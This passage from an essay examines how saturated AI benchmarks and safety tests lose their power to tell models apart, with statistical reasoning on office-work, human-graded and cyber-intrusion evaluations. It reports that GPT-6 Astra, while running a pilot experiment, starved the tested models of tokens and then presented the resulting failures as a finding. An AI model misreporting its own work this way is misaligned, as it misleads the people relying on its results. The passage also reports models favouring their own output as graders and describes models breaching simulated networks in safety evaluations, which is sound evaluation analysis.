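Evaluators can also keep the tasks and change how they score them. Toloka, a data-labelling company, runs each of its office-work tasks five times and counts a task as solved only if all five runs succeed. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* reports scores under this rule of 57.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 50.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

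Requiring a model to pass all five runs of a task widens the gaps between high scores. If a model has the same chance p of passing each task on any run, it passes all five runs with probability p⁵. Two models that pass 95% and 98% of single runs would then score 77% and 90%, so a 3-point gap becomes 13 points.

As with the hard subset, the wider gap isn't stronger evidence. On 500 tasks, the 13-point gap under the stricter rule is 5.7 standard errors, while the 3-point gap in the plain average of the same five runs would be 5.8. Running the tasks five times strengthens the evidence, and the stricter rule only makes the result easier to see.

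The five-run rule does add information when models fail in different ways. Suppose one model always passes the same 80% of tasks, and another has an 80% chance of passing each task. Both average 80%, but the first scores 80% under the rule and the second scores 33%. A company that wants a model to work unsupervised would much prefer the first, at least for the tasks it passes.

Speed can also separate models. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer's programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Those times would still separate the two models if both had scored 100%.

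Cost per success combines price with reliability:

cost per success = average cost of an attempt / success rate

A model that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $400 per success, while one that costs $200 per attempt and always succeeds costs $200 per success. Once every model always succeeds, cost per success equals cost per attempt, which can still differ between models.

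Price is an awkward measure of ability, though. Cognition calculates FrontierCode's costs from list prices, including public discounts, so a sale could improve a model's cost ranking without any change to the model. Evaluators who want to compare the models themselves should also publish the number of tokens or steps each attempt took.

### Human grading

Many tasks are missing from automatic benchmarks because no program can grade them. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard when the benchmark came out. Later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, Claude Opus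 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

Those scores are all well below the maximum. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is 18 projects, or about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent samples. The 2-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be due to chance.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried something similar with the work of Epoch AI's own staff. They gave models jobs such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements.

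A score of 65% still means failure on this test, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check might have passed this work if it only confirmed that the experiment ran and produced a report.

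Hong and colleagues also removed one task because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This is a strong reason to retire an item, since people had checked that the model could do the work and had begun to rely on it. But removing solved tasks lowers the average score. If models average 65% on the 11 remaining tasks, putting back one they do perfectly would raise the average to 68%. Without a record of the removed tasks, scores could stay flat for years while models took over more of the work.

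### A tie on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The leading models score very close together on it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives 166 for Fable 5.1. The two scores for Fable 5.1 differ by as much as the lead Lee reports, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is more capable.

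Even if the models tied exactly on the index, the average could hide differences that would matter a lot to someone who only wants to write software. GPT-6 Astra had a record score of 170 on maths benchmarks, but on software benchmarks it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

The November round of Epoch AI's work study shows a bigger difference. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the successors of October's two leaders, roughly tie on the index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

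The strength of the evidence for the 17-point average gap depends on how much the gap varied between tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that the October round had 11 tasks. If the standard deviation across tasks was 20 points, the standard error of the average is 6 points, and a 17-point gap is strong evidence. If the standard deviation was 30 points, the standard error is 9 and the evidence is borderline. The tasks also come from a single employer, so a law firm or a hospital might find a gap of a different size or in the opposite direction.

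Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that models with equal benchmark scores are equally useful. Benchmarks favour clearly specified tasks with checkable answers, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended work and work that needed judgement. Two models can be equally good at benchmark-style tasks but differ considerably on this other work. I suspect this is common among the top models, but one study of six models can't establish it.

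Replacing Epoch AI's graders with a language model would be risky. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model grader could have hidden the shortfall that the study was designed to measure.

### When a saturated test is a safety test

When a test of a dangerous ability saturates, a developer loses an argument for releasing the model. For example, a model that can't break into a small, poorly defended network in a simulation is unlikely to break into a well-defended one, so the developer can use the failure to argue that the model adds little risk of this kind. Once a model passes, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards work or that the model fails a harder test.

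Even a model that scores zero may be able to succeed occasionally. If a model fails all of its n attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% after 10 failures, 10% after 30 and 3% after 100. Where a single success would do serious harm, ten failures are not very reassuring. The same model might also succeed with a better agent program.

A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and describes this as the most the test can measure. A later model can't score higher, even if it is more dangerous.

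The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used up its tests quickly. Its first two simulated networks were small and undefended. In a later round of testing, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview got through one of them in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 got through that first network in 3 of 10. AISI could still have ranked models by these success rates with enough attempts, but the difference between 6 and 3 out of 10 is only 1.4 standard errors.

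AISI then built harder networks. Zero Energy, the hardest, took five months to design, build and secure, and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the December results:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 completed runs | All 12 runs |
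| Median cost of a success | None | $429 | $168 |
| Median time | None | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |

The test went from unsolved to fully solved in one generation of models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. Because a model either passes or fails the network as a whole, the test behaves like a single item in item response theory, too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for both Astra models.

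With 11 or 12 successes and no failures, either Astra model's true success rate could be as low as about 75%. Their costs do suggest a difference, since the median successful run was 2.6 times cheaper with GPT-6.2 Astra than with the other model. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheapest reported run cost $50, less than a third of its median, so costs vary a lot between runs. If they typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, the medians still differ by about 2.6 standard errors. A price cut alone wouldn't explain the difference in cost, because the median time fell by a similar factor.

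In a safety test, cost also matters in itself, because far more people can afford an attack that costs $168 than one that costs $50,000, even if both always work. The published medians exclude GPT-6 Astra's unfinished runs, which a real attacker would also have to pay for.

The results overstate the danger in some ways, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. If the error affected both Astra models equally, the cost comparison is still fair. Despite these limitations, AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", OpenAI's category for the most serious cyber capability. Neither the perfect pass rate nor the falling cost can show how the models would do against a harder network.

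A test with several levels of difficulty leaves more room. For Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company tried GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges in four tiers:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The first three tiers separate the two models, and both score zero on the last. Another of Irregular's test suites, a set of 22 smaller challenges, is nearly saturated because GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once.

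The tier names don't reliably predict how well models do. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three tiers, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Models may therefore be closer to solving Elite challenges than the name suggests. A developer citing zero scores on these challenges as evidence of safety would need to report how many there were and how many times the model attempted each one.
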